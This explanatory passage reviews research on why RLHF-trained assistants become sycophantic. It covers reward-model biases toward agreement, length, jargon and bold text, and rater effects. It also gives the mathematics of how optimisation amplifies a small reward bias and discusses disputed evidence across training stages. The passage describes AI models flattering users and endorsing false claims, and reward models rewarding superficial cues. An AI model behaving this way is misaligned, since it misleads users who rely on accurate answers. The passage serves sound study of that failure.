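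For many of the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic response when a truthful one was available. Sharma and colleagues asked a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 responses and had the reward model pick the best. About 75% of the picks were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. They concluded that human preferences are one of several causes of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and instruction tuning probably contributed too.

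### Agreement is often the right answer

One limitation of the regression is that it treats agreement with a user who is right the same as agreement with a user who is wrong. If most users in a dataset are right, raters who care only about accuracy will still choose the more agreeable response more often.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated warranted agreement from the unwarranted kind. The researchers, who work at Meta, had an LLM grader find the claims in each user's message and judge whether each was valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or impossible to verify. The grader then placed each response on a scale of agreeability from 0, a strong challenge to the user, to 6, explicit validation. For each dataset they computed

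agreeability gap = share of pairs where the preferred response is more agreeable − share where it is less agreeable

They graded 41,783 instances from three datasets that differ in who does the judging. In HH-RLHF, crowd-workers choose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users talk to two models at once and vote for the answer they prefer. Community Alignment, which is meant to capture differences in values, asks people in five countries to choose among four responses.

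| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

(Agreeability gaps in percentage points, as measured by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.)

The overall gaps are modest, and ties were the most common result in every dataset. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs, less agreeable in 24.9%, and equally agreeable in the rest. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time. This is close to the roughly 56% that Sharma and colleagues found in the same dataset, although they held other features constant and the Meta researchers did not. The two papers differ more in their interpretation of the effect than in its estimated size.

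Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that their results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators like agreement. Much of the gap in agreement between preferred and rejected responses comes from cases where the user was right. Raters also tended to reject responses that wrongly challenged a valid claim, as good raters should. Inappropriate agreement was slightly more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

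The +23.4 for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is the main exception, and it is serious. Voters on Chatbot Arena are usually the people who asked the question, so wanting to be agreed with can directly affect their votes. For example, someone who has read a partner's private messages and wants to hear that this was justified might vote for the response that says so.

### Why the datasets differ

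The researchers give two reasons for the contrast between datasets. First, the datasets differ in their mix of claims and users. HH-RLHF has a larger share of valid claims, while Chatbot Arena has more invalid ones and many more users who signal that they don't want to hear disagreement. Raters generally favoured agreement more in conversations with such users. When users in Chatbot Arena made invalid claims but were open to disagreement, the gap was −3.5, meaning voters leaned slightly towards the response that challenged the user. Second, Community Alignment has more conversations about morality and about how users see themselves.

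The other reason is the annotation protocol, meaning who rates the responses and what instructions they get. Someone voting for a favourite chatbot may just pick the answer they enjoyed, while someone in a study of values may think harder about what a good answer would be. The mix of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the gaps of +23.4 and −2.3 both concern invalid moral claims. But no one randomly assigned the instructions, and the datasets also contain responses from different models. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable response may have come from a model that was better in other ways.

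The form of the question can also affect the answer. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on how people's labels vary, warns that asking people to choose between two responses tends to favour the more assertive or rhetorically striking one. This fits the weight Sharma and colleagues found for assertiveness. The paper recommends collecting ratings and written demonstrations as well as comparisons.

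A reward model can learn to favor agreement with users who are wrong, even if raters reward agreement only when the user is right. Suppose nine in ten users in a dataset are right and raters choose accordingly. A reward model that can't check the users' claims will predict most of these choices correctly by scoring agreement higher, and it will then do the same when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train any models on the three datasets, so they can't say how often it happens.

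The LLM grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, adds some uncertainty. It matched the majority label of three of the researchers on 275 of 299 responses, and two other models that regraded part of the data also found positive overall gaps in all three datasets. On individual pairs, however, any two of the graders agreed about which response was more validating (or that neither was) only 54% to 61% of the time. Random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but they make the results for smaller categories less certain. The result for Community Alignment was near zero, but among its American annotators the gap for invalid factual claims was +10.1, based on 375 pairs.

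### Isolating a cue by rewriting the response

Preference datasets show which features correlate with a response being preferred, but not which ones cause it. Raters may prefer a longer response because it is longer or because it contains more useful information. Separating these explanations requires comparing two responses that differ in length and as little else as possible.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made such pairs for five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each cue, they proceeded as follows:

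1. GPT-4o answered 100 queries.
2. It rewrote each answer to add the cue, for example by turning plain words about blood pressure into talk of "hemodynamic homeostasis".
3. It rewrote the result again to take the cue out.
4. A reward model scored the two rewritten versions.

The second rewrite is compared with the first in place of the original answer, which also lacks the added cue, because rewriting changes small things that no one asked for, such as the polish of the sentences. If both versions are rewrites, both are more likely to contain these accidental changes.

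People judged the same pairs, three to a pair, and the majority decided. This allowed the researchers to compute two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the reward model scores the version with the cue higher

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the reward model's choice differs from the human majority's

"Conflict rate" is a clearer name than "miscalibration" here, because the measure has nothing to do with stated confidence. A reward model's skew should be compared with the skew of the human choices rather than with 50%, because people may like the cue too. The skews can match even when the conflict rate is high. If people prefer the longer version in 40 pairs out of 100 and the reward model prefers it in 40 of the other pairs, both skews are 40% and the conflict rate is 80%.

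Across the five cues, the reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, but the rate varied widely by cue. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often, so conflict was low. For length, the reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and people in only 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The conflict rate was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness, which means the reward models matched people's choices less often than random guessing would.

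The results for sycophancy were different. People chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often, so they did not exaggerate the human tendency. LLM judges did, choosing the agreeable version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. The rewriting mostly made the tone more validating, so this result concerns flattery more than false statements.

The human judgements have weaknesses too. Bharadwaj and colleagues report how well the three raters agreed, counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds. Three raters choosing at random would average 75%. Actual agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, so the majority verdict on any one of these pairs means little, and some conflict with it was unavoidable. The comparison of skews is more reliable because it averages over all the pairs. Agreement was higher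 for lists (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%), although the vagueness raters were three of the researchers, who could presumably recognise the vague versions.

### How a weak cue becomes a strong one

Bharadwaj and colleagues also computed the correlation between how much of a cue a response had and whether it was preferred. Averaged over the five cues, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. People slightly disliked these cues when nothing else differed, while the reward model clearly favoured them.

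The training data may explain this. All four reward models in the study learned from the same preference data, and the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from it. When only one response in a pair used a list, raters preferred it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time. Yet people chose the response with jargon in only 20.9% of the rewritten pairs, where jargon brought no other advantage. This is most likely because technical answers in ordinary data are often better informed, and raters chose them for the information.

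A reward model's training data records only which answer won. In a medical answer, technical vocabulary is easier to detect than accuracy, so the model can learn to reward the vocabulary. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the version with jargon lost, the models' preference for jargon fell almost to the human level, which fits this explanation.

Formatting shows the process even more clearly, because a program can count it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted formatting patterns in several preference datasets. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred response averaged 192 words and the rejected one 160. Lists appeared in 38.8% of preferred responses and 31.7% of rejected ones. The differences were larger when GPT-4 judged responses for the AlpacaEval benchmark. Bold text appeared in 42.8% of the responses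 it preferred and 16.8% of those it rejected.

They then took responses with a given pattern, removed the pattern, and checked which version a reward model scored higher. An unbiased reward model would choose the patterned version about half the time. The table shows the results for FsfairX, an open reward model, and how often each pattern appears in its training data, which consists of 700,000 pairs with labels from several sources.

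| Pattern | In preferred responses | In rejected responses | Reward model chooses the patterned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Links | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative opening or tone | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

In all six rows, the reward model leans the same way as its data, even where the difference in the data is less than a percentage point. The counts alone can't prove that the data caused each preference, but six matches out of six would be unlikely by chance.

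A figure of 95.5% shows that the bonus for bold text is consistent, but does not show that it is large. The two versions are identical except for the pattern, so even a tiny bonus is enough to win almost every comparison. Testing whether formatting can outweigh content requires comparing responses that differ in both. Zhang and colleagues give only individual examples of this, in which bold text led GPT-4 to choose the worse answer. A small bonus can still matter during training, because a model can add bold text much more easily than it can improve an answer.

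### How little biased data it takes

Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they controlled how much bias the data contained. They began with preference data from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses scored by GPT-4, and deleted every example that contained the pattern under study. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred response had the pattern and the rejected response was the same text without it. They trained a reward model on the mixture and tested it on other pairs that differed only in the pattern.

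| Biased pairs added | Chooses lists | Chooses bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs and 0.14% is about 100. For lists, the first hundred or so pairs produced most of the effect.

A few pairs are enough because the rest of the data contain no evidence about the pattern. Only pairs that differ in bold text affect what a reward model learns about bold text, and here the preference went the same way in every such pair. In ordinary data, responses with lists differ from their rivals in many other respects and sometimes lose. The experiment therefore shows how sensitive reward models are to a clean signal, not how biased a typical dataset will make them. But a rare cue can still do harm. A developer could inspect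 a random sample of several hundred pairs and find only two or three of the ones that taught the bias.

Deleting the relevant examples didn't fully remove the bias either. With no bold text left in its training data, the reward model still chose the bold version 57.5% of the time. The remaining preference may have come from the Llama 3 assistant that the reward model was built on, which often used bold text.

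How raters reach their verdict may also matter. The formatting biases were weaker in the original UltraFeedback data than in the other datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that this is because GPT-4 had to score instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately before the scores were averaged, which left less room for a general impression.

### When raters err together

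Developers usually deal with unreliable raters by collecting more labels and checking how often the raters agree. This works if the raters' mistakes are independent, because one rater's mistake in favour of response A cancels another's in favour of B, but not if raters tend to err in the same direction.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets of human feedback and found that inconsistency among raters was systematic and directional. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness.

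*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that working conditions could shift many raters' judgements in the same direction. Companies often hire raters through a small number of contractors, so large groups may share the same schedules, pay, rules and exposure to disturbing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect raters left exhausted or distressed by these conditions to favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation and are slow to move on to advice.

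Their argument can be put in numbers, which they chose only for illustration. Suppose raters would normally be split evenly between two responses. A fifth of the labels come from raters under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response. The overall preference for that response is then

0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53

Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions would make the estimate of 0.53 more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.50. A reward model that fits these labels scores the validating response about 0.12 higher, and optimisation can then enlarge the effect.

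Measuring agreement between raters would not reveal this shared shift. Two raters picked at random agree 50% of the time when the split is 50–50, and 50.2% of the time when it is 53–47. If the shift were larger, agreement would rise further, and a manager might mistake the bias for better quality. Testing the reward model on held-out labels doesn't help if the same workforce supplied them, because a model that has learned the shift will predict those labels better. OpenAI's test on held-out contractors has the same limitation.

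Shared conditions also reduce the amount of independent information in a dataset. If raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between the judgements of people in the same group is 0.1, the standard formula for clustered surveys divides the number of raters by 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9 to get the effective number. A workforce of 1,000 then provides about as much information as 48 independent raters. This loss of precision is separate from the bias, since the shift to 0.53 would occur even if the strained raters had no connection to each other, as long as strain pushed them all the same way.

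So far this is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that strain has changed preference labels, and no one has measured the correlation among raters that their example assumes. The documented cases of psychological harm come mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, which expose workers to worse material than most preference ranking does. If the hypothesis is right, a rater's choices should drift over a long session or after a run of distressing prompts, and raters who share a workplace should drift together. If choices stay stable after accounting for topics and any changes in the instructions, the hypothesis is much weaker. Testing this requires rater identities, timestamps and task histories, which companies rarely publish.

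## How does optimisation enlarge a bias in the reward?

In the example of raters under strain, a 53–47 split in favour of the validating response became a reward difference of 0.12. Training can turn that into a much larger difference in behaviour. If the starting model gives the validating response half the time, a model that solves the training problem exactly gives it 62% of the time at β = 4 and 77% at β = 10.

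Shapira and colleagues worked out when optimisation enlarges a behaviour in this way. Their main case is a user who believes something false, but the result holds for anything measurable in a response, such as length or bold text.

### Why a behaviour grows

Take one prompt in which the user states a false claim. Let A be 1 if a response endorses the claim and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of A over the starting model's responses is the endorsement rate. Write w for the weight e^(β × reward) in the exact solution, and Z for the average of w over the starting model's responses, which is the number that rescales the probabilities. With E for an average over the starting model's responses, the new endorsement rate is E[A × w] / Z and the old one is E[A]. Because Z is simply E[w], subtracting gives

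new rate − old rate = (E[A × w] − E[A] × E[w]) / Z = Cov(A, w) / Z

Z is always positive, so the direction of the change depends only on the covariance. Endorsement rises if the responses that endorse the claim tend to have above-average weight, and falls if they tend to have below-average weight.

Optimisation increases sycophancy if the agreeing responses a model writes to a prompt score higher than its other responses, even if the reward model doesn't reward agreement itself. The agreeing responses may score higher because, perhaps, they are more fluent or don't hedge. The same reward model can therefore increase sycophancy in one starting model and reduce it in another.

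Since every response here either endorses the claim or doesn't, the formula simplifies to a comparison of two groups. Let p be the starting endorsement rate, m₁ the average weight of the agreeing responses and m₀ the average weight of the others, which the rest of this section treats as corrections. Then

new rate − old rate = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Put another way, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by m₁/m₀.

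### A worked example

Suppose the starting model endorses a false claim 30% of the time, and every agreeing response has a reward 0.5 higher than every correction. Then m₁/m₀ is e^(0.5 × β). At β = 2 this factor is about 2.72, so training raises the odds of endorsement from 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 to 1.16, and the endorsement rate becomes 54%. At β = 4 the factor is 7.39 and the rate reaches 76%. A reward gap of 0.5 corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing response over the correction 62% of the time, so at β = 4 the model endorses the claim more often than raters choose the agreeing response.

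The same gap has much less effect on a model that rarely endorses the claim to begin with.

| Starting endorsement rate | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 10% | 15% | 23% | 45% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |

(Endorsement rates after training when agreement has a reward advantage of 0.5.)

The factor p × (1 − p) explains the difference. It is 0.21 for a model that endorses the claim 30% of the time and 0.0099 for one that endorses it 1% of the time. When a model almost always gives the same kind of answer, optimisation has few differing answers to select from. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user's stance, is nearly immune. That conclusion has a limit, because strong enough pressure will eventually make a rare response common, as the last column of the table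 shows.

The starting rate p also has to be measured on the prompt that contains the user's false claim. A model may answer a neutral question correctly 99% of the time but endorse the wrong answer 30% of the time once the user has suggested it. In that case, the first row applies rather than the last.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Only the product of β and the reward matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Optimisation with β = 4 and one reward model may therefore be weaker than with β = 2 and another.

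### When the average reward is a poor guide

When β is small, e^(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and the change becomes approximately

β × p × (1 − p) × (mean reward of agreeing responses − mean reward of corrections)

In the example at β = 0.1, this predicts an increase of 1.05 percentage points, and the exact increase is 1.06. So when optimisation pressure is weak, a developer can tell whether training will increase sycophancy just by comparing two average rewards.

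Under stronger pressure, comparing average rewards can wrongly predict which behaviour will increase, because the weight on a response grows exponentially with its reward and a few very high scores come to dominate. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a counterexample. To illustrate it with numbers, suppose every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections have a reward of 0 and the tenth, an unusually good one, has a reward of 3. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.3. If endorsement starts at 30%, it rises to 34% at β = 0.5, but then falls to 29% at β = 1 and 7% at β = 2 as the excellent corrections become more common.

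The same thing can happen in the harmful direction, when a few agreeing responses score extremely well and most score badly. This is a practical concern because the reward distributions Shapira and colleagues plotted for three randomly chosen prompts were skewed to different degrees.

### The same effect in best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule. For each response, let U be the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher. The procedure returns a response only if the other N − 1 samples all score below it, which has probability U^(N − 1), and any of the N samples could be the winner. The procedure therefore multiplies each response's probability by N × U^(N − 1), and

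new rate − old rate = N × Cov(A, U^(N − 1))

With N = 4, a response in the middle of the ranking becomes half as likely as before, and one at the top becomes four times as likely. This formula is exact, unlike the one for PPO. It also depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, not on the size of the reward gap.

Even a small bias in the reward can have a large effect under best-of-N sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of N responses however narrow the margin. If every agreeing response scores even slightly higher than every correction, best-of-4 returns an agreeing response whenever at least one of the four samples agrees. A starting agreement rate of 30% becomes 76%, and a starting rate of 1% becomes 4%. With N = 32, the 1% becomes 28%.

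### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Optimisation enlarges the gap between agreeing and correcting responses, but the gap comes from the reward. To trace it to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the false claim and the other corrects it, because only these pairs can show how raters value agreement against correction.

The raters' tilt is the average, over all mixed pairs, of the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing response. If the probability of that preference is P, the log-odds are log(P / (1 − P)). If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' choices exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, the tilt equals the mean reward of the agreeing responses minus the mean reward of the others. In that case, weak optimisation will increase sycophancy if the tilt is positive.

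A majority of raters favouring agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive tilt, because log-odds give lopsided verdicts much more weight than close ones. The table shows two invented cases in which all corrections have the same reward and the agreeing responses are of two kinds.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of agreeing responses beat a correction | 60% of the time | 40% of the time |
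| The other 10% beat a correction | 1% of the time | 99% of the time |
| Raters prefer agreement overall | 54% | 46% |
| Tilt (mean reward gap) | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| Endorsement after training at β = 1, starting from 30% | 37% | 82% |

In case 1, raters usually prefer agreement, but a few absurd agreeing responses get such low rewards that the average reward is lower for agreement than for disagreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist however large the majority favouring agreement is. The lower average limits endorsement only at first, because training soon stops producing the absurd responses. Endorsement rises once β exceeds about 0.1.

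Case 2 is more worrying. Raters usually prefer the correction, but a few agreeing responses win almost every time. These responses make up only 3% of the starting model's output, but moderate optimisation pressure makes them most of the trained model's output. The persuasive replies that Sharma and colleagues selected from 4,096 attempts could be responses of this kind, at least on misconceptions that raters cannot check.

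Real preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In another counterexample from Shapira and colleagues, raters prefer response b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time and c to b 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. The raters' tilt here is +0.32 in favour of agreement, but the best-fitting rewards favour correction by 0.07.

A large enough tilt still carries over to the reward. If the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by 2 percentage points on average, and all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a tilt above 0.22 guarantees a positive reward gap. At a tilt of 0.22, raters choose the agreeing response about 56% of the time.

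The bias also depends on the prompt. Raters may favour the response that agrees with the user about a tax cut, whether the user supports or opposes it. Balancing a dataset between the two sides of an issue would not remove this bias, since the reward model can learn from both halves to favour agreement with the user.

### Does it matter who wrote the prompt?

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour responses that agree with the user. A rater may not share the user's belief but still like a response that is supportive or spares the user embarrassment. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and prefer the response they think is true.

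The second reason leads to a prediction, which they call the author-coupling conjecture. A rater who wrote the prompt always shares the belief expressed in it, while an independent rater shares it only sometimes. Training on the judgements of prompt authors should therefore produce more sycophantic reward models and assistants than training on those of independent raters.

Suppose, as an invented example, that raters who hold a misconception, including the prompt's author, choose the agreeing response 70% of the time, and other raters choose it 40% of the time. If a fifth of the population holds the misconception, independent raters would choose agreement 46% of the time, and the reward would favour the correction. If four fifths hold it, they would choose agreement 64% of the time, and the reward would still favour agreement. Using independent raters should therefore help least with the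 most widespread misconceptions.

Nobody has tested the conjecture directly. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, votes strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. This fits the prediction, but the datasets in that comparison also differed in other ways. The prediction also fits an episode in spring 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it had become fawning. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI attributed the problem to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which had weakened the influence of other reward models. These users had written the prompts themselves, but they also rated quickly and by impression, and either could explain the result.

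In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, some crowd-workers chose the sycophantic reply even though they had not written the prompts. So the bias toward sycophancy can't come only from people judging replies to their own prompts. A proper test would have each prompt's author and a randomly chosen stranger judge the same responses.

### How often do reward models favour agreement?

To test whether real reward models have such gaps, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set and added a mistaken user. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user questioned the model's first answer with the same "Are you sure?" message as in the earlier tests.

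For each prompt they generated 128 responses, instructing the model to support the user's stance in 64 and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. When a user suspected that muscle turns into fat without exercise, one response of the first kind began by telling the user they were basically right, and one of the second kind explained that muscle can't turn into fat. Three open reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the responses.

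On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had a higher average reward than the corrections. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. All three therefore usually gave corrections the higher reward, but they rewarded sycophancy often enough to matter.

Part of the measured gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style. An instruction to support the user also changes a response's tone, and perhaps its length, and the researchers did not control for either. The theory also concerns responses that the starting model writes without such instructions, whereas these responses were written with them. Not every prompt contained a real misconception. One of the three prompts for which the researchers plotted reward distributions asks for the assistant's favourite colour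 and suggests blue.

A second test addresses some of these problems. The researchers divided the prompts by the direction of the measured gap and gave them to a different model, an instruction-tuned Llama 3, this time without telling it whether to agree. They then applied best-of-N with the same reward model. As N increased, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where the gap had favoured agreement and fell on those where it had favoured correction. So a gap measured on artificial responses from one model predicted how selection would affect the ordinary responses of another.

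This confirms only the second step of the argument, from the reward to behaviour, and only the direction of the change. The first step, from raters to the reward, remains a mathematical result, because nobody measured the bias of the people whose choices trained these reward models.

Shapira and colleagues also found that a version of the Llama model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the instruction-tuned version it started from. This agrees with the theory but is weaker evidence, because they used an existing public model instead of training one against the rewards they had measured.

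### Where real training departs from the theory

The proofs assume a reward model with unlimited data and capacity, and an optimiser that reaches the exact solution for every prompt. In practice, reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, and training stops early. For pipelines without a drift penalty, the formula taken literally predicts a model that gives only its highest-scoring response to each prompt. No actual training run reaches that point, so the theory can't give a numerical prediction for those pipelines.

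The theory's most important simplification is probably that it treats each prompt separately, so the reward on one prompt has no influence on the response to another. In a neural network, all prompts share the same weights, and training on one affects the responses to others. The assistant can therefore overgeneralise from agreeing with users who are right, much as a reward model can, and become more agreeable towards users who are wrong, even if the reward always favours correcting them.

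This might help to explain why two results from Anthropic conflict, a question Sharma and colleagues left open. Best-of-N sampling with the Claude 2 reward model made an assistant less likely to repeat users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model repeated such mistakes more often as training went on, and its feedback on a text depended more on whether the user liked the text. If both methods only reweighted the same responses to the same prompts, their effects should normally go in the same direction. But best-of-N selects among responses to the test prompt itself, while reinforcement learning changes the model on other prompts and the change carries over to the test prompt. The two experiments also used different starting models, which would be enough to reverse the sign of the covariance.

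### The dispute over the 2022 evidence

The theory gives conditions under which RLHF increases sycophancy, but whether RLHF usually does so is an empirical question. Much of the argument began with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a test that researchers still use. In each prompt, a user describes themselves, including their views on politics, philosophy or research on language processing, and then asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view.

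People have drawn different conclusions from the results of Perez and colleagues (2022). *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, a 2023 research post, took them to show that both larger model size and RLHF increase sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues, in a passage that connects sycophancy with preference training, cite the paper as part of their evidence that sycophancy tends to grow with model size. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the paper as finding that large pretrained models already agreed with the user's stated opinion and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this. This last reading is the better one, and on it the clear effect in the data is that of model size.

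Even the effect of size may not be general. Yao and colleagues note that Google researchers found the same pattern in base PaLM models with 62 billion or more parameters, and that instruction tuning increased it. But when the blogger nostalgebraist repeated part of the test on OpenAI's models, the base models showed little or no sycophancy, and only some later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

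In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran the opinion test on three open models whose developers had released a checkpoint after every training stage.

| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

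(Percentage of answers that match the user's opinion, as measured by Yang and colleagues.)

Instruction tuning raised the sycophancy score in all three models, by 8 to 20 points. Preference training raised it by 7.2 points in Tülu 3, by 2.2 in OLMo 3 and not at all in SmolLM3. On two further tests, of factual answers under pushback and of personal advice, preference training lowered the score in four of six cases. Overall, preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four, but the average change across all nine was close to zero. The largest increase after instruction tuning was nearly 12 points, in OLMo 3, and it came in a stage after preference training that used verifiable rewards.

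These results are evidence against the common claim that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They don't contradict the covariance theorem, which allows changes in both directions and predicts small changes when a model already agrees 92% of the time. Opinion questions also fall outside Shapira and colleagues' definition of sycophancy, since a user's view on a philosophical question isn't a false belief.

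Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things as sycophancy. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. They measured how firmly a model held its answer separately from how strongly the user's claim pushed it, both as differences in log-probability. Suppose the claim reduces the lead of a model's own answer over the user's suggestion by 1.5. A model that starts with a lead of 2 keeps its answer, while one that starts with a lead of 1 switches. The second looks more sycophantic, although the claim influenced both equally. Post-training tends to make models firmer, so a count of changed answers can miss influence that is still there.

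With this method, Yao and colleagues found that every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source. But base models largely kept their answers when the user merely asked whether they were sure, while every post-trained checkpoint dropped its answers more often than its base model did. When the user objected by naming another answer, most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. Confident knowledge therefore protects a model less in conversation than the worked example might suggest. Other studies disagree about when in training models start to drop answers because a user objects. Yao and colleagues cite one in which base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time, and another in which the behaviour grew mainly during preference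 training.

Comparing the training stages of a single model can also mislead us about where a bias came from. Developers often use stronger assistants to write the demonstrations for instruction tuning, and those assistants have usually been through preference training. Recent pretraining data probably also include a good deal of chatbot text. Before its own preference training begins, a model could therefore pick up an agreeableness that raters originally rewarded in another model. In the measurements by Yang and colleagues, this agreeableness would appear to come from instruction tuning or pretraining, and removing the bias from the new model's preference data would do little to prevent it.

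## What changes when an AI model supplies the preferences?

An older assistant can pass on its habits to a new model by rating the new model's responses, as well as by writing its instruction data. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model picks the better response or scores each one, and the rest of the training is the same as with human raters. Optimisation can therefore amplify an AI rater's slant, just as it can a human rater's. The two slants differ in where they come from and how easily a developer can find them.

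### From a constitution to rubrics

The best-known early version came from Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without collecting any human judgements about harm, so they wrote 16 short principles, the "constitution", and had a model apply them. The method has two stages:

1. An assistant trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that tries to draw out something harmful. It then criticises its own answer in the light of a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it, and repeats this several times. A base model learns from the rewritten answers through instruction tuning.
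2. The resulting model writes two answers to each prompt. A feedback model, usually a base model, reads both answers with one of the principles and answers a multiple-choice question about which is better. One principle asks for the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. A reward model learns from these verdicts, and reinforcement learning follows.

The feedback model's verdicts are probabilities, so the reward model can learn that one answer is only slightly better. But when the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its verdicts were close to 0% or 100%. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99% preference implies a reward gap of 4.6, while a 60% preference implies only 0.4. Bai and colleagues therefore limited these verdicts to between 40% and 60%. Without the limit, the trained assistants gave more extreme responses.

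The reward model still learned partly from human preferences. Crowd-workers supplied 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, and the AI model supplied 182,831 about harmlessness.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI feedback with human feedback. RLAIF performed about as well as RLHF on summarising and on helpful and harmless dialogue. It could improve on the instruction-tuned model even when the AI rater was the same checkpoint that training started from. Taking scores straight from a language model during reinforcement learning, without a reward model, worked better than the usual version of RLAIF.

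AI feedback began with pairwise comparisons, as Lambert describes, and later spread to rubrics. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks that no program can check. An AI model judges whether a response meets each criterion in the rubric, and the reward combines those judgements. A criterion for medical advice might be that the response tells the user when to seek emergency care.

### Does a written principle remove the raters' bias?

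AI feedback is cheap, but the more interesting argument for it is that the standard for judging responses is written down. Anyone can read 16 principles to see what is meant to be rewarded, which nobody could work out by reading tens of thousands of human comparisons. A model can also apply a principle that human raters neglect.

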